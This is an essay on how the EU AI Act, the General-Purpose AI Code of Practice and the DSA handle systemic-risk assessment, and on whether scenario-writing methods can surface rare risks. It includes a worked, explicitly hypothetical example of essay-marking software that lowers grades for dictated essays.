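The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that come from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. The definition excludes a grave harm limited to 15 households, but it could include an improbable disaster that would affect everyone, even if only one person has thought of it.

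Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. The European Commission's *Recital 114* says that insiders or independent outsiders can run the tests. These tests are a good way to find rare behaviour, such as explaining how to make a weapon once in 10,000 attempts. They reveal much less about how society might change when millions of people use a model that behaves normally.

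The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to look for other risks. The code lists surveys, community consultations and other participatory research among the methods they may use, but doesn't require any of these.

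The code also tells signatories to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. Unlike the scenarios Kieslich and colleagues propose, these come after the list of risks. The code's scenarios help a company work out how a cyberattack, for example, might unfold, but they are unlikely to add a risk that nobody had listed.

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), signing does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that an official harmonised standard would. The Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models. A developer that does not follow the code must show that it complies by other adequate means.

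The DSA's yearly assessments are broader. Large platforms must consider actual and foreseeable harm from the design and use of their services, and independent auditors check their work. According to a recital, platforms should, where appropriate, involve representatives of their users, affected groups, independent experts and civil society. The 2026 amendments make the DSA assessment the starting point for AI built into a very large platform.

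The first published reports appeared in late 2024. A coalition of civil-society organisations analysed them in March 2025 and complained that platforms concentrated on harmful content that users post and gave too little attention to their own designs, such as the systems that recommend content. The coalition also wanted more meaningful consultation. The full assessments could be better than this criticism suggests, because the organisations campaign on the subject and companies may remove confidential material from the public versions, but readers can't check.

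EU authorities must also publish a yearly overview of "the most prominent and recurrent" systemic risks. This helps identify problems that several platforms share, but a risk that one platform reports once could easily be left out. The authorities could add a list of risks that appeared in only one report.

### Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning

In *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) criticise current assessments on four grounds. They argue that the companies that carry out assessments have an interest in which risks they find, and that experts miss impacts outside their own experience. They also argue that assessors prefer what they can measure, and that the law covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The last point is slightly overstated, since Article 9 also requires providers to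 evaluate other risks that appear in their monitoring data.

Their alternative is scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE), which studies people and technology together. It generalises the method behind their stories about AI in the news and personal chatbots. Varied participants read about a technology, write a story alone and reflect on it. Researchers then label the impacts in the stories. Organisers can use SSE in a survey or at a workshop, and they should include members of marginalised groups. Participants can also suggest remedies for the harm in their stories. Researchers may count the impacts, but they keep quotations to show what the writers imagined.

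*Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) adds examples and a guidebook for scientists, policymakers and legislators. It presents SSE as one of several methods assessors can use, and calls for assessments that go beyond compliance and checklists.

Kieslich and colleagues expect several objections, most of which the 2024 paper also discusses. One is that SSE doesn't produce the standardised measurements that industry and standards bodies prefer. They reply that such measurements leave out much of what matters, and that they want to use SSE to supplement the measurements, not replace them. They don't expect companies to adopt SSE voluntarily, so they want policymakers to make methods like it compulsory.

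They answer the objection that SSE can be expensive by saying that protecting citizens need not be cheap. They also admit that the instructions can bias the stories, and recommend thinking carefully about what to tell participants. Because some marginalised people may be unable or unwilling to take part, they want organisers to build trust and to include researchers from different cultural backgrounds.

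These are reasonable answers, but Kieslich and colleagues promise too much in saying that SSE identifies "unknown unknowns". If a participant can write a story about a risk, somebody already has some idea of it. SSE can tell assessors what other people know or suspect, which is more modest but still useful. The earlier studies also don't show that a company using SSE would produce a better risk assessment, because none of them followed a real one.

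### What a duty to find rare risks would cost

Writers' fees for a small exercise are low. Those for *Anticipating Impacts* came to about £1,750, including bonuses. But organisers would need about 3,000 writers to be fairly sure of hearing a concern that one person in 1,000 would raise. At the same rate, the fees would be about £33,000, and reading the stories at five minutes each would take 250 hours.

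If 500 schools and colleges each did this for the same exam software, together they would spend about £16.5 million in fees. If the provider or a public body did it once and shared the stories, the cost would be £66 each. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly recommends that deployers assess the risks of particular uses rather than systemic risks. A school can find out how software affects its own pupils but cannot study the effects on education across Europe.

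Enforcement is a harder problem than cost. An inspector can check whether a system passed a test, but can't easily judge whether a company has considered enough possible harms, because one more story might always reveal a new one. If harm then occurs, it will look foreseeable in hindsight, and a court may blame the company for missing something that no reasonable search would have found. A less scrupulous company could also submit 3,000 stories as evidence of diligence without having read them.

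In the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, legislators said that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected, partly because technical standards arrived late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". A vague new duty to look for rare risks would add to the difficulty, because companies would again have to comply without knowing how much was enough.

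A duty to follow certain steps would be easier to enforce than a duty to find every risk. For example, the law could require a deployer to recruit a few people from each group on its Article 27 list, publish the instructions it gave them, keep every concern raised only once, and record what it did about each. An auditor could check this in a few days. A company could still follow the steps without much thought, but it would have to leave a record the people affected could challenge.

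### From a story to a measured risk

Suppose a public exam board plans to buy software that marks essays. Each year 100,000 pupils take its exams, and 1,200 of them dictate their answers to a computer because of a disability. The board asks 300 people for stories about the software. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Only one participant, who teaches disabled pupils, mentions dictation. This participant writes about Lena, a 16-year-old with a tremor who uses a dictation program. The program mishears several technical terms and runs her paragraphs together. The marking software gives her a low grade, and she loses her place on a science course.

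The board writes that the software may give dictated essays lower marks because of transcription errors, even if the content is equally good. If the board filed this story under "discrimination" instead, it would probably join 40 stories about race and sex, and this mechanism would be lost. Two other teachers confirm that the dictation program makes such errors, and the figure of 1,200 pupils comes from exam records.

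The board next asks the provider for a test. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so a provider will measure this effect only if somebody has already thought of it. A general accuracy test would almost certainly miss it. If the 1.2% of pupils who dictate their essays lost four marks out of 100 on average, the average for all pupils would fall by only about 0.05 marks.

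The provider has people read 200 typed essays aloud to the dictation program, which produces a second version of each with the same content. Human examiners, following the board's rules on transcription errors, give both versions the same grade. The provider decides in advance that the software may lower the grade of at most 2 percent of dictated essays.

The software lowers the grade of 30 of the 200 essays and raises none. At that 15 percent rate, about 180 of the 1,200 pupils would lose a grade each year, though allowing for chance in a sample of this size, the true figure could be from about 125 to 250. The risk in the teacher's story now has an estimated probability and a known group of victims.

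The provider changes the software to ignore transcription errors and repeats the test on 200 new essays. Two of them, or 1 percent, lose a grade, which is within the limit. But the sample is small, so the true rate could still be about 3.5 percent. The board therefore decides that human examiners will mark all dictated essays, which takes 200 hours a year at ten minutes per essay. The board also records appeals by pupils who dictated their answers, in case some essays reach the software by mistake.

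If the test had found no difference, the board would have spent some money to learn that one teacher's worry was unfounded. It should publish that result too, so other boards don't have to repeat the test.

Not every story leads to a test like this. Another participant might write that pupils will stop caring about their essays once they know only a machine will read them. The provider can't measure that in a laboratory, and may say it can't fix the problem by redesigning the software. But the board could introduce the software in a randomly chosen half of its regions and survey pupils in all regions for two years before deciding whether to extend it to the rest.
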